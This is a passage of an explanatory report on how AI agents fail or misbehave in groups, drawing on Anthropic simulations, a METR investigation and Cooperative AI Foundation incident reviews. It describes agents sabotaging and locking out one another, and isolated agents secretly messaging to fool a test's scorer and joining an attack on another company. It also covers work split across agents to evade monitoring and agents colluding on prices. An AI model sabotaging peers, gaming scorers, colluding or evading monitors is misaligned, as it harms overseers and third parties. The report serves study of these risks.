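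Anthropic simulated an open conflict between agents after observing similar behaviour in real use. Three agents with the same base model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another's work. Across 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. These rates come from the simulation and don't measure how often such conflicts occur in practice.

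Agents can also fail to combine what they know even when their interests agree. In another of Anthropic's simulations, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents pointed to the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 runs, while groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In MAST, withheld information accounts for under 1% of labels. That share could be much higher in teams whose members start with different information, as agents working for different people usually do.

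### Spread and collusion outside simulations

The clearest real case of spread involved agents from a single company, OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged messages during a test in July 2026 and worked together on ways to fool the test's automated scorer. In about 700 cases, agents also joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds that agents treated their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

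This confirms that agents can draw one another into harmful activity without a researcher planting the idea. But some of the agents might have done the same without any messages, because they had similar tasks and the same incentive to fool the scorer, so 700 out of 1,200 is not an infection rate like those in the simulations. The case also fits the definition of collusion used in the experiments, because the agents cooperated at the expense of the people running the test. However, it happened inside one company during testing, so it is not evidence about agents that customers use or that belong to different owners.

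The Foundation describes another real incident, in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude for cyber espionage. They divided the harmful work among several agents, so Anthropic's monitoring did not detect it. No agent needed to corrupt another, because a person had divided the work. Most experiments on spread look for harmful text that passes from agent to agent, so they would miss this danger. A monitor that checked every command could also miss it if it assessed each action separately.

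Simulations produced the other findings on spread, including the infection rates for shared files and the ideas that agents passed on in their own words. Real offices may differ in how often people share files and whether anyone notices a strange instruction.

The evidence on price collusion is also simulated. Most earlier experiments had only two firms, so Anthropic's result with three to eight agents is notable. The agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched one another's publicly listed prices to the penny. But the agents had identical costs and were all Claude models, which probably made coordination easier. Identical prices are also weak evidence of collusion by themselves, because sellers with equal costs would charge the same under full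 competition. Prices that stayed well above cost would be stronger evidence. In a real market, customers could also leave and new sellers could enter.
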